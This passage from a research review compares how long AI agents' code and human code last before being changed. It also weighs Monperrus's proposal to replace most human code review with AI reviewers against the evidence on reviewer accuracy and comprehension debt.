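For *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) measured how long code lasts before someone changes it. They followed 648,959 lines from merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025, and counted each pull request equally so that a few huge ones wouldn't dominate the result. With this weighting, later commits had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's. At any given time, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to be changed than a person's line in the same repository. When they counted every line equally, the difference was no longer statistically clear.

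*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers, tested how much such choices matter by analyzing the data in 88 ways. In nearly all of them, code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code. The result for Devin, which works more independently, depended on the statistical method. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across repositories found that Devin's code was changed sooner. Only 3 did after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together.

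In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) found no clear overall difference between agents' and people's lines in how soon they were changed, but agents' lines were corrected at 1.49 times the rate of people's. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab repeated this analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the reasons for changes.

Even a reliable finding that agents' code lasts longer would be hard to interpret. The code may be better. It may also be in parts of the program that rarely need changes, as Rahman, Begoug and Shihab point out. Or developers may build around it because nobody understands it and they fear breaking something. Code can also last because nobody has noticed a bug in it, as with the missing payment key, where the faulty line would count as surviving code until someone noticed the double charges.

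Edit counts can't show which of these explanations is right. A better test would be to have developers make the same change to code written by agents and code written by people, then compare how long they take and how many bugs they introduce. If developers avoid agents' code because they don't understand it, they should be slower and introduce more bugs when they change it, whereas if the code is good, the work should go smoothly.

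### Should people stop reviewing code?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that requiring people to inspect agents' code is a dead end. He thinks agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects, enforcing style and explaining changes to the team, better or more cheaply than people can. He says human review adds little assurance, because agents' code looks right, the tests pass and a thorough check takes too much effort, and that reviewers become a bottleneck as agents write more code. He would have an independent agent approve routine changes and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and cases where an agent reports uncertainty.

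The evidence on human reviewers partly supports Monperrus. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, reviewers often missed flaws they hadn't been told to look for. But Monperrus's paper reports no new experiment, and he is more confident in AI reviewers than the evidence justifies. In tests by Shen and colleagues, even the best AI reviewer accepted 45% of wrong patches that had passed their original tests. Monperrus proposes running several AI reviewers and requiring them to agree, so that they catch defects a single one misses. However, Yang and colleagues found that combining reviews raised detection only slightly, even with models from different companies.

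His proposal is weakest on judgment calls that nobody flagged. He accepts that people should review changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen, and the payment retry is one of these. But the agent that wrote it didn't notice there was an open question, and an AI reviewer may not either. The change would then go through as routine.

Defenders of human review also argue that careful review is how a team comes to understand its code and feel responsible for it. Many practitioners make this argument in the 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads that Agarwal and colleagues sampled to build a theory of how AI is changing review, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. One wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". Shallow review leaves what the paper calls comprehension debt, code that the team uses but doesn't understand. This makes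 the next review harder, so reviewers understand even less.

The same argument applies to reviewing specifications instead of code. In this theory, people who focus on intent and architecture build up comprehension debt even if they review carefully, because they never learn how the code works in detail. Monperrus thinks agents can explain the code on demand, but concedes that teams could lose informal knowledge and would need pair programming or mentoring to preserve it.

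Accountability is a weaker reason to require a person's approval for every change. Somebody has to answer for a harmful change, but a person who approves it without reading it hasn't checked it for harm. Practitioners in the sample argue that holding authors responsible for agents' code improves reviews, and a team can do that whether or not a colleague approves each change. Many also favor requiring human approval only for important changes, since requiring it for all of them causes delays. Monperrus proposes something similar.

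The theory organizes practitioners' opinions but doesn't test them, and the sample overrepresents vocal early adopters and companies with products to sell. The practitioners also disagree about whether fully automated review improves or harms code quality.

A company could test this by randomly assigning its routine changes to AI review alone or to AI and human review, then counting later fixes. Suppose the fix rates were 2.3% with human review and 3.7% without it, the gap Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found between people's and agents' changes. Detecting that gap with 80% probability would take about 2,500 changes in each group, or roughly six months at 40 routine merges per working day. Comprehension debt might take longer to appear. The company could measure it by timing engineers as they repair a fault in code from each group.
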